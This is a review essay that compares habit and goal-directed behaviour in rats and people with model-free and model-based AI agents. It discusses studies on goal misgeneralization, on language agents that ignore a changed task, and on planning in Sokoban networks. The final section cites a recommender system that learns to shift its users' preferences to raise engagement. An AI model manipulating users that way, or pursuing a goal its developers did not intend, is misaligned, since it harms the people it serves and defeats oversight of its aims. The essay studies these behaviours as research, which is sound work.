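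An agent that relies on a predictive map can be sensitive to devaluation and slow to notice a changed contingency, as rats with hippocampal lesions were. However, reliance on such a map is unlikely to explain the rats' behavior. Carvalho and colleagues discuss the hippocampus as a place where the brain may store the map, so damage there should remove it rather than leave the rats relying on it.

### Changing rewards, routes and choices in people

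Momennejad and colleagues (2017) tested whether people store expected visits. In their first experiment, 58 participants each played 20 short games. Each game had two sequences of three pictures, one ending in a larger reward than the other. Participants watched the sequences and then rated which starting picture led to more reward.

In the next phase, each sequence began at its middle picture. In eight games the experimenters swapped the final rewards (reward revaluation), and in eight others they swapped which final picture followed which middle one (transition revaluation). Nothing changed in the remaining four. Participants then rated the starting pictures again, without having seen them since the change.

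The change in rewards and the change in transitions each reverse which starting picture is better. A learner with stored values should adjust to neither, because it has had no new experience of the starting pictures, and a planner should adjust equally to both. *Toward the Emergence of Intelligent Control* (2024) notes that researchers have traditionally taken both kinds of adjustment as signs of model-based learning. A learner with only a successor representation should adjust to the new rewards but not to the new transitions.

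People adjusted to both changes, but more to the change in rewards (t(57) = 2.89, p < 0.01). They also took longer to give their final rating after a change in transitions. A mixture of stored values and planning can't produce this difference in adjustment, since it would weaken both adjustments equally. Momennejad and colleagues concluded that people combine a successor representation with planning, and that the slower ratings may reflect extra planning in the games that needed it.

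People might find new transitions harder to learn than new rewards. A second experiment, with 88 people in the analysis, addressed this by adding a policy revaluation. Participants moved through the rooms of a castle, choosing first between two middle rooms and then between exits to rooms with rewards. In the policy revaluation, a large new reward appeared in a room they could reach from the middle room they had been avoiding. Participants learned about the reward by starting from the middle rooms, then made one choice from the starting room.

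In the policy change, participants had to learn only about a reward, but reaching it required a new choice in the middle room. If the only difficulty were learning transitions, they should have done as well after this change as after an ordinary reward change. Instead, the odds that they switched their first choice were about 1.9 times higher after the ordinary reward change than after the policy change, and 2.2 times higher than after a transition change. The odds did not differ significantly between the policy and transition changes (p = 0.58).

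This pattern is good evidence that people use something like a successor representation, because it is unusual and the theory predicted it in advance. It isn't evidence that people rarely plan, because even after the two harder changes they switched far more often than when nothing had changed, which stored visits alone can't explain.

### Learning from replayed experience

The computer scientist Richard Sutton proposed another way to get flexible behaviour from stored values, in a design from 1990 called Dyna. A Dyna agent always chooses by its stored values, but it also learns a model of its surroundings. When it isn't busy, it proceeds as follows:

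1. It recalls a state and an action it took there.
2. It uses the model to generate the next state and the reward.
3. It updates the stored value as if this had just happened.

With enough replay, an agent's stored values come to reflect any change it has learned about. In the blocked-corridor example, the agent would lower the value of entering the corridor and then, by replaying the lever press, lower the value of pressing, so its next choice at the lever would look planned.

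Gershman, Markman and Otto (2014), in *Retrospective Revaluation in Sequential Decision Making*, looked for this kind of learning in students. On the first screen, option A earned 2 cents and led to a second screen where the choices paid 1 or 2 cents. Option B earned 1 cent and led to a different second screen where the choices paid 10 or 25 cents. Participants first learned where A and B led. They then made 20 first-screen choices for money, without going on to the second screens, and mostly picked A. Next they made 30 or 50 choices on the second screens alone. Finally, they chose between A and B ten more times, and only the first-screen payment counted.

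A correct planner should have kept choosing A, because 2 cents is more than 1 and the later screens no longer mattered. A model-free learner should also have kept choosing A, because it had never experienced B's payment together with the 25 cents. But a Dyna agent would have been replaying B, which would raise B's stored value towards 1 + 25 = 26 cents, compared with 2 + 2 = 4 for A. The agent couldn't reverse this increase when the experimenters shortened the task.

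Some participants had to count high-pitched tones while they learned about the second screens, which should leave less capacity for replay.

| Experiment and condition | Chose B before | Chose B at the end |
|---|---|---|
| 1: no counting | 12% | 56% |
| 1: counting | 11% | 41% |
| 2: counting, 30 choices | 13% | 33% |
| 2: counting, 50 choices | 10% | 54% |
| 3: counting, no rest | 12% | 40% |
| 3: counting, then 3 minutes' rest | 11% | 54% |

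Counting reduced the shift towards B, and either extra trials or three minutes of listening quietly to piano music restored it. The effect of this rest is the most distinctive result, because participants received no new information during it. But the result is also fairly weak (p < 0.05), and the degrees of freedom printed for that test don't match the number of participants.

The students might instead have been planning two steps ahead because they misunderstood the final phase. The initial instructions had told them to consider where each first choice led. Gershman and colleagues therefore ran two more experiments in which some participants counted tones during the final choices, when planning would require working memory. Counting at this stage made no significant difference, even when new instructions stated that later choices would not affect earnings. Bayesian analyses favoured no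 effect by about four to one in one experiment and five to one in the other.

The shift towards B doesn't by itself distinguish Dyna from a successor representation, which would also credit B with the 25 cents that usually came later. Rest should help a Dyna agent but not an agent that only multiplies stored visits by rewards. Gershman and colleagues showed in simulations that Dyna reproduces the general pattern, but they don't claim it is the only explanation.

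The next table compares how the learners respond when they encounter a change only at a later state and then choose again from the start.

| Learner | New reward, same route | New transition | New reward that needs a new choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stored value | No adjustment | No adjustment | No adjustment |
| Repetition | No adjustment | No adjustment | No adjustment |
| Successor representation | Adjusts at once | No adjustment | No adjustment |
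| Dyna | Adjusts after replay | Adjusts after replay | Adjusts after replay |
| Model-based | Adjusts at once | Adjusts at once | Adjusts at once |

Ordinary outcome devaluation belongs in the first column of changes. It can show that behaviour depends on the outcome's current value, which is one of Dickinson's criteria for goal-directed action. To show that an agent planned, an experimenter also has to change a route or the best policy, and leave the agent little time for replay.

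### The two-step task

Researchers usually estimate planning in people with the two-step task, which Daw, Gershman and colleagues introduced in 2011. Each first choice leads to its usual second stage on 70% of trials and to the other on 30%. The chances of winning drift slowly, so people have to keep learning for the whole session, typically about 200 trials.

The analysis measures whether a person repeats their first choice on the next trial. In a simplified version of the task with no second choice, the left key usually leads to box A and the right key to box B, and each box either pays out or does not.

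Suppose both boxes and both keys start with a value of 0.5, the learning rate is 0.5, and β = 5. Habit strengths start equal and have a learning rate of 0.01. The table gives the chance of repeating the first choice.

| Last trial | Stored value | Repetition | Planner | Half stored value, half planner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usual box, win | 78% | 51% | 62% | 71% |
| Usual box, no win | 22% | 51% | 38% | 29% |
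| Other box, win | 78% | 51% | 38% | 59% |
| Other box, no win | 22% | 51% | 62% | 41% |

The stored-value learner responds to the win alone. The planner's response to a win reverses when the transition was unusual, because the other key is then more likely to lead back to the winning box. Researchers use this interaction as the model-based score:

score = (usual, win − other, win) − (usual, no win − other, no win)

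The planner scores 0.49, the mixture scores 0.23, and both the stored-value learner and the repeater score 0. The overall effect of winning serves as the model-free score. Researchers also fit a weight ω to the whole series of choices:

Q = ωQ_MB + (1 − ω)Q_MF

where Q_MB is the planner's value for an option and Q_MF is the stored value.

Daw, Gershman and colleagues found that people's choices resembled the mixture, and many later studies found the same. But a successor representation produces the same numbers as the planner. The agent has stored that left leads to box A on 70% of trials, so it needs only the latest value of each box. A high model-based score is therefore no better evidence that someone looked ahead than passing a devaluation test.

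### Do the scores predict devaluation?

If model-free learning produces habits, people with high model-free scores should be less sensitive to devaluation, and people with high model-based scores more sensitive. *Devaluation and sequential decisions* (Friedel, Koch and colleagues, 2014) compared a devaluation task with a two-step task in the same people. In the devaluation task, hungry men learned which pictures earned chocolate milk or tomato juice, ate chocolate pudding or tomato soup until they were full, and then chose again without receiving either drink. In the two-step task, they made choices for money.

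Among the 13 men who completed both tasks properly, a higher model-based score went with a larger shift away from the devalued drink (ρ = 0.71). With so few people, the true correlation could plausibly be from about 0.2 to 0.9. The model-free measures were unrelated to the shift.

*Model-based learning protects against forming habits* (Gillan, Otto and colleagues, 2015) used larger samples and devalued the rewards of the two-step task itself. In the first experiment, 90 people played two versions of the task at once, one for gold coins and one for silver. Every choice cost 1 cent and each coin was worth 25 cents. After 200 trials, participants learned that the container for one kind of coin was full, so any more of those coins would earn them nothing. They then had 20 trials without seeing any results, and the sensible response was to stop making choices in the game for the worthless coins.

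The second experiment, with 95 people, used one game in which one box gave gold coins and the other silver. After 150 ordinary trials, one type of coin was made much easier to win for the next 50, until people chose the option leading to it 72% of the time. The container for that coin then filled up, so the coin lost its value. People could no longer pass the test by noticing which game they were in, because they had to know which option led to which coin.

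| Predictor of sensitivity to devaluation | Experiment 1 | Experiment 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Model-based score | p = 0.004 | p = 0.0002 |
| Model-free score | p = 0.67 | p = 0.70 |

People with higher model-based scores were more sensitive to devaluation in both experiments. In the first experiment, people whose sensitivity to devaluation was one standard deviation below average showed essentially no sign of model-based learning. Neither misunderstanding the instructions nor continuing to collect the worthless coins explained the relation.

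Part of the relation in the second experiment may arise because both measures depend on the same knowledge. Getting a high model-based score and avoiding the worthless coin both require knowing where each option leads. Someone who never learned the transitions would therefore do badly on both measures, even without a strong habit.

The lack of a relation with model-free scores does not fit easily with the stored-value account of habit. Gillan and colleagues caution against drawing strong conclusions from a null result and offer several possible explanations. Everyone might have a similar habitual tendency, which only those who plan can override. Model-free and model-based learning might be two ends of one scale, which the model-based score measures better than the model-free score does. Or model-free learning might be unrelated to habit. Friedel and colleagues add that neither task involved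 overtraining, and that drifting rewards may prevent strong habits from forming.

The results don't clearly support the repetition account either. In Gillan and colleagues' first experiment, a fitted tendency to repeat choices was unrelated to devaluation sensitivity. In the second, people who repeated their choices more were slightly more sensitive to devaluation (p = 0.024). Nebe and colleagues found almost no correlation between habit measures from separate tasks, so the link Gillan and colleagues found may depend on testing the same choices people had just learned.

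### Other ways to get a high or low score

Akam, Costa and Dayan (2015) warned that extensive practice could produce a model-free habit that looks like planning. Suppose one box pays out 75% of the time and the other 25%, and the better box stays the same for many trials. After a win from box A, A has a 75% chance of being the better box. Pressing left then wins on 55% of trials and pressing right on 45%.

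An agent could learn these numbers by trial and error if its state included "I last won from box A". It would press left after any win from A, whichever key had taken it there, and so get a high model-based score without learning where either key leads. Learning separate values for each kind of previous trial takes a lot of experience, so this is a bigger problem for animals with thousands of trials than for people with 200. Such an agent would also fail Gillan and colleagues' second devaluation test, because its stored values would not change when the container filled. People with high model-based scores tended to pass that test, so few of them can have relied on this method alone.

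Feher da Silva and Hare (2020) made the opposite criticism, that people who plan with a mistaken model can appear to be model-free. For example, someone might think an unusual transition means the keys have swapped destinations. If they press left, unexpectedly reach box B and win, they will press left again to get back to B, but if they don't win, they will press right, which matches the stored-value pattern. Feher da Silva and Hare also found that more detailed instructions made people's choices primarily model-based, which suggests that confusion had contributed to low scores in earlier experiments. Dezfouli and Balleine had already shown that a planner choosing whole sequences can also produce the stored-value pattern.

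Held, Lesage and colleagues (2025) reply to these criticisms in *When models matter*, a study of how people decide when to plan. Their version of the task had two starting screens, each with a different pair of spaceships. One ship from each pair always flew to the same planet. A person who finds treasure on a planet should choose the ship that goes there even if the other screen comes up next, but a model-free learner has to learn about each ship separately.

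For 125 trials, the starting screen changed on 80% of trials for one group and stayed the same on 80% for the other. Both groups then had 125 trials with equal numbers of changes and repeats. Among the 140 participants, those used to frequent changes had a higher average weight on model-based control, 0.79 against 0.67 (p < 0.01, one-tailed). Those used to repeats were more inclined to stick with the same ship regardless of reward (p = 0.046).

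Held and colleagues argue that their conclusion would hold even if the apparently model-free choices came from a simple but wrong model. They were studying whether people learn when a more demanding strategy is worth the effort, and using such a model would still be the less demanding strategy. This is a reasonable defence of their study, but it requires them to give up the claim that the choices reveal stored values.

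The evidence for a change in strategy is also mixed. Held and colleagues found no reliable difference between the groups in how often people returned to a planet after a good or bad result. A difference appeared only in the fitted weight, which depends on the model describing people's behavior reasonably well.

### Whether a low score is a habit

A low model-based score does not by itself show that someone's behaviour is habitual. A person can score low by relying on stored values or repeating old choices, but also by choosing at random, failing to learn the transitions, or planning with the wrong model. The standard two-step task also does not test a practised response with outcome devaluation or contingency degradation.

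Gillan and colleagues found that low scorers were more likely than others to keep choosing a devalued coin. A researcher comparing large groups could use the score as a rough indicator of who is at risk of forming habits. But it can't establish that a particular person has a habit, and a treatment that raised the score might only have made the task easier to understand. To check for a habit, the researcher would still need to run one of those tests on a response the person has practised.

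## Can an agent trained without a model be goal-directed?

Knowing an artificial agent's training algorithm may not be enough to tell whether the agent is goal-directed or habitual. Psychologists have to infer how a rat or a person learned a response, but developers know how their agent learned because they chose the algorithm. They could therefore skip the tests and call an agent goal-directed if it uses model-based reinforcement learning and habitual if it uses model-free reinforcement learning.

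AI safety researchers have debated online whether to equate being goal-directed with planning from a model. The case for doing so starts with two players of noughts and crosses. One knows the rules and searches through the possible continuations before each move, while the other looks up each move in a giant table that covers every position. They play identically, but only the first seems to be trying to win, and the difference between them looks like the one between planning and stored responses. A planner can also change course as soon as it learns that its actions have different effects, as people expect of something that pursues a goal. The equation fits habits less well, because behaviour can lack a goal without being a habit. A robot that twitches all day isn't goal-directed, but its twitching isn't a habit, since a habit at least suited the conditions in which the agent learned it.

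Critics who deny that goal-directed control is the same as model-based control have counterexamples. OpenAI Five and AlphaStar learned complex video games by model-free methods, yet they seem to pursue victory as much as any planner does. A maze-solver that keeps its right hand on the wall has no model, but it reaches the exit of any maze that has no loops. Conversely, an agent that plans with a model it never updates will keep heading for a corridor after someone has blocked it. One reply is that a maze-solver that had learned the right-hand rule itself would have inferred it from a model of mazes, but it could also have learned the rule by trial and error.

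Part of the disagreement is about the definition. One side classifies agents by their algorithm. Dickinson's criteria concern what an action depends on at the moment of choice, whatever process produced the agent. The two definitions often disagree:

| Agent | Has a model? | Adjusts to a new route? | Adjusts when the outcome loses value? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planner that keeps learning | Yes | Yes | Yes |
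| Planner that never updates what it knows | Yes | No | No |
| Learner with stored values | No | After new experience | After new experience |
| Wall-follower | No | Yes | No |
| Network trained model-free, with its current goal as an input | Not explicitly | Depends on training | Depends on training |

The wall-follower can handle new mazes, but if someone moved the prize from the exit to the centre, it would still walk to the exit. The last row is the hardest to settle by appealing to definitions, because "model-free" describes how training changed the network's weights (the numbers that determine its responses) and does not limit what the finished network computes.

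### Devaluing an outcome for an artificial agent

Many networks stop learning once training ends, which leaves the agent with a fixed policy π(a | h), where h is everything it has observed so far. If an experimenter changes only the reward function, h stays the same, and so does the probability of every action. This is true even of a fixed policy that plans perfectly. A rat that had never tasted the spoiled pellets would also keep pressing the lever, and that would not make its pressing a habit. A devaluation test is therefore informative only if the agent can find out that the outcome has lost its value, through its observations, a goal input or further training.

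Further training comes closest to the experiments on rats. Suppose an agent has learned to press a lever for red pellets and pull a chain for blue ones. The experimenter resumes training in a room without the lever or the chain, where the agent now loses a point for each red pellet, then freezes the weights and brings back the lever and chain. If the agent stored its values in a table, the value of pressing the lever would not change. A neural network uses the same weights in every situation, so the agent might press the lever less merely because the extra training disrupted its behaviour in general. To control for this, the experimenter could devalue the blue pellets instead in an identical copy of the agent. Schulz and Scheuber (2026), in *When Can an AI Agent Serve as a Model of Human Psychopathology?*, likewise recommend comparing a machine with an identical copy that lacks the relevant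 history.

They also point out a problem specific to language models, which learn by predicting text that describes how people behave. A model told that a reward is now worthless might stop working for it because people in stories do. Schulz and Scheuber audited 43 studies that applied psychiatric terms to machines or induced comparable states in them, and none had excluded this kind of explanation. Letting the model discover the loss of value through the results of its own actions would at least avoid describing the expected response.

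An agent can observe that its situation has changed and still act as before. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) describes agents that earn a point for each apple and lose one when a monster hits them. Shields protect them from monsters but earn no points, so they are useless once the monsters are gone. An agent trained only on 25-step episodes kept collecting shields anyway, because it had rarely been without monsters during training. Agents trained on 100-step episodes had experienced the stage without monsters, and they switched to apples when they reached it.

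The first agent might have a habit of collecting shields, or it might have come to want them. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) offers a formal way to decide. For the agent's behaviour τ in the new environment, a researcher compares

p_agt(τ) with p_dev(τ)

where p_agt(τ) is the probability of that behaviour if the agent is pursuing some reward function, and p_dev(τ) is its probability if the agent is a "device" that merely executes an unoptimised policy. If the first is larger, the behaviour counts as goal-directed, even if the goal is the wrong one. The result depends on which reward functions and devices the researcher considered plausible beforehand. With a generous enough list of goals, the shield-collector will always turn out to want shields, which is the objection that habit researchers make to hidden goals in people.

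Some failures that look like habits are unrelated to the value of outcomes. In a maze from *Bad Habits* (2023), a green or purple signal at the start indicates which of two goals will earn a point. Once the agent has settled on a different path to each goal, its location is enough to determine where to go, so it can forget the signal. Because its learning is policy-specific, it can't tell which goal to choose when ice pushes it off its usual path, even though the value of each goal hasn't changed.

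### Language agents that ignore a new task

Language agents, in which a language model chooses actions in a text-based environment, receive their goal as a written task, so an experimenter can change the goal without changing anything else. In *Diagnosing Task Insensitivity in Language Agents*, Liu, Lin and colleagues (2026) replaced the task with "xxxx" partway through an episode and told the models they could ask for clarification. OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol still acted in 81% of responses in a household environment, 37% in a science environment and 95% in a shopping environment. In the household environment, it acted in 99.7% of responses when the situation suggested an obvious next step and in 29% when it did not.

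They then substituted a real task that made the next recorded action wrong. For example, a demonstration might continue by selecting a blue product when the new task is to select a red one. Seven smaller models generally became more likely to repeat the recorded action despite the new task as they trained on demonstrations for up to 800 updates. One model, trained to restate its task first, correctly wrote that two phones belonged in the safe but then put the phone in a drawer.

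This increase in repetition resembles the effect of overtraining in rats, but the measure counts repetitions among all responses, so some of the increase could come from models getting better at producing valid actions of any kind. Training on demonstrations strengthens the recorded action regardless of its outcome, which is closer to habit as repetition than to habit as a stored value. One model trained by reinforcement learning also became more persistent, so imitation is not the only cause.

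Liu and colleagues reduced the problem by changing the training objective. Their method compares how well the model predicts the recorded response when given the right task and when given a similar but wrong one. It penalises the model if the difference becomes smaller than it was before training. For one model, the average success rate in unfamiliar settings rose from 42.5% to 47.6%.

An agent that fails to adjust may still encode the information it needs. In *Represented but Not Used*, Luo, Pan and colleagues (2026) trained a linear probe, a simple classifier that reads a network's internal activity, to identify the best action for three small language models. In 34% to 58% of situations in a navigation task, the probe identified the best action but the model chose a worse one. The reverse happened in less than 2%. The probe also worked when the agent needed to take a detour, so it wasn't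 relying only on the straight-line direction to the goal.

A probe can find information that a network never uses, and changing the activity along the probe's direction had little consistent effect on choices. Changing it based on how activity naturally differs between better and worse actions raised one model's average shopping reward from 0.358 to 0.452. These agents failed to act on what they represented, which in an animal experiment would be a failure to combine knowledge with value. By Dickinson's criteria, recording an action's value somewhere inside the agent isn't enough to make the action goal-directed.

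### Planning in networks trained without a model

In 2018, Wang and colleagues trained recurrent networks on the two-step task with a model-free method. The networks received their last action and reward as inputs, so they could respond to changing rewards even with fixed weights, and their choices showed the model-based pattern. This was early evidence that a model-free algorithm can produce an agent that behaves like a planner. However, the networks had trained on many episodes of the same task, and Akam and colleagues warned that an agent can learn rules that imitate planning under this condition.

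A harder test is Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. Boxes can't be pulled, so a wrong push can make the puzzle unsolvable. In *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning*, Guez, Mirza and colleagues (2019) trained a recurrent network that processes each observation several times before it moves. Its design did not require it to simulate the future. After a billion steps, it solved 99% of new puzzles. An agent with built-in forward simulation solved 84%, though its developers had reported 90% under different training conditions.

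Guez and colleagues defined planning by its effects. A planner should generalise to new situations, learn from limited data and do better with more time to compute. Their network solved about 5% more of the medium-difficulty puzzles when they made it wait a few steps before its first move, while a simpler recurrent network gained nothing from waiting. This suggests that their network was still processing the puzzle during the wait, but behaviour alone can't show what it computed.

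In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) examined the internal activity of a network of the same type. They counted an agent as planning only if it formed plans, evaluated them by predicting their consequences, and acted on them. They first trained probes to predict, for each square of the board, the direction from which the agent would next enter and the direction in which it would next push a box off. Probes given the network's activity did far better than probes given only the board, so the network had computed information about its future moves.

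Together, the predictions for all squares formed routes from boxes to targets. The routes grew forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets, and the network sometimes replaced a blocked route with a longer one. When the researchers made the agent stand still for five steps, the probes became more accurate, as expected if the plan was improving.

To test whether these plans controlled behaviour, Bush and colleagues built puzzles with a short route and a longer one. Each probe has a direction w_k in the network's activity that corresponds to a prediction k, such as "no box will leave this square". Adding that direction to the activity g at a square,

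g′ = g + w_k

should make the network plan as if k were true. They used this to block the short route and encourage the long one. The table shows how often the agent solved the puzzle by the longer route, compared with the effect of random directions of similar size.

| Layer changed | Agent's route: probe | Agent's route: random | Box's route: probe | Box's route: random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 34% | 56% | 32% |
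| 2 | 90% | 30% | 73% | 31% |
| 3 | 99% | 28% | 81% | 4% |

This is strong evidence that the network acted on its plans. The evidence that it evaluated them is weaker, because it comes mostly from selected examples.

In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) partly filled that gap by tracing how a similar network builds its plans. They found 59 channels that store future moves. Erasing what these channels carried over from earlier steps lowered the proportion of puzzles solved by 58%, compared with 11% for the 37 other channels. Connections between the channels encode how each move changes a position, which amounts to part of a model. Obstacles produce negative activity that spreads back along a planned route and removes its last few steps, so another route can replace it. The researchers found the same kinds of channels and connections in four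 other networks.

The network also seems to take extra time when it needs it. *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (2024) reports that it sometimes paces before committing to a move, which gives its plan time to settle. An earlier version, *Planning Behavior in a Recurrent Neural Network That Plays Sokoban*, reports that the benefit of extra time appears early in training and later fades only on easier puzzles. This resembles the way rats stop pausing at a familiar junction. The network may still plan on easier puzzles but have learned to finish its plan in the usual time.

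These studies show that model-free training can produce a planner, but not that the planner would pass a devaluation test. Every target in Sokoban is always worth filling, and the experiments changed the network's plans without changing what any target was worth. The network's moves depend on what they will lead to, which satisfies one of Dickinson's criteria, but the value it places on filling targets may be as fixed as the wall-follower's course to the exit. The minimum-description-length agent did follow a cue to the current goal, but it had been trained with both goals.

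Researchers could test for the missing criterion by colouring Sokoban's targets and displaying what each colour is currently worth. They could train an agent on most combinations of puzzles and values, then test it on the rest. An agent that had only memorised what to do for each display should fail on the new combinations, while one that combined its knowledge of the puzzle with the displayed values should leave the worthless targets for last or ignore them. Bush and colleagues note that it is still unknown whether a generic agent can learn to plan in a generic environment, and most of the detailed evidence comes from networks whose internal layout matches Sokoban's grid.

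### Acting with intent but without a plan

Ashton and Franklin (2022), in *Model-Free RL Agents Demonstrate System 1-Like Intentionality*, argue that model-free agents can act with intent even though they don't plan. They compare these agents to System 1, Daniel Kahneman's name for fast, automatic thinking, which he contrasts with the slow deliberation of System 2. A trained model-free agent recognises a situation and looks up a response, much as people do when they act from habit, and many philosophers regard habitual actions as intentional. Ashton and Franklin acknowledge that psychologists dispute whether there are two such systems.

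They apply a definition from the legal philosopher R. A. Duff. Someone acts with the intention of bringing about an outcome if they want it, believe the action might cause it, and act because of that belief. They argue that the reward function supplies the desire. Training might supply the belief and its influence on the action, because it makes an action more likely if that action has tended to bring about the rewarded outcome. But they suspect that this stretches the word "belief" too far, since an agent without a model doesn't know what its action will cause.

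Duff's definition is close to Dickinson's criteria, so devaluing the pellets is a good test of the argument. A well-trained rat that keeps pressing a lever for pellets it would refuse to eat once wanted them but no longer does. The same is true of an agent with a fixed policy after its designers change the reward function, since the policy need not represent the reward function that shaped it. Ashton and Franklin's argument therefore shows only what training selected the behaviour for, not what the agent now wants.

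They also consider another of Duff's tests, by which people intend an effect if they would regard their action as a failure without it. An agent that stores values could register such a failure as a negative prediction error. But a missing pellet and a missing drop of sucrose of equal value would produce the same error, so the error can't show which one the agent intended to get.

Ashton and Franklin's description of model-free agents as pure System 1 thinkers is also too general. It fits an agent that looks up stored responses in a table, but the Sokoban networks plan routes before they move and revise them. Ashton and Franklin mistakenly infer how an agent chooses from how it learned, as do people who equate goal-directed behaviour with model-based learning.

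They also conclude, more cautiously and more defensibly, that one can attribute intent to a model-free agent only by considering it together with the environment that trained it. Their example is a recommender system that learns to change its users' preferences because doing so increases engagement. Its training history could show that it changed preferences as a means to engagement and not as a side effect, which matters for laws that depend on intent. To find out whether the system would stop changing preferences once that no longer increased engagement, its developers would still have to change the outcome, give the system a way to learn of the change, and see what it did.
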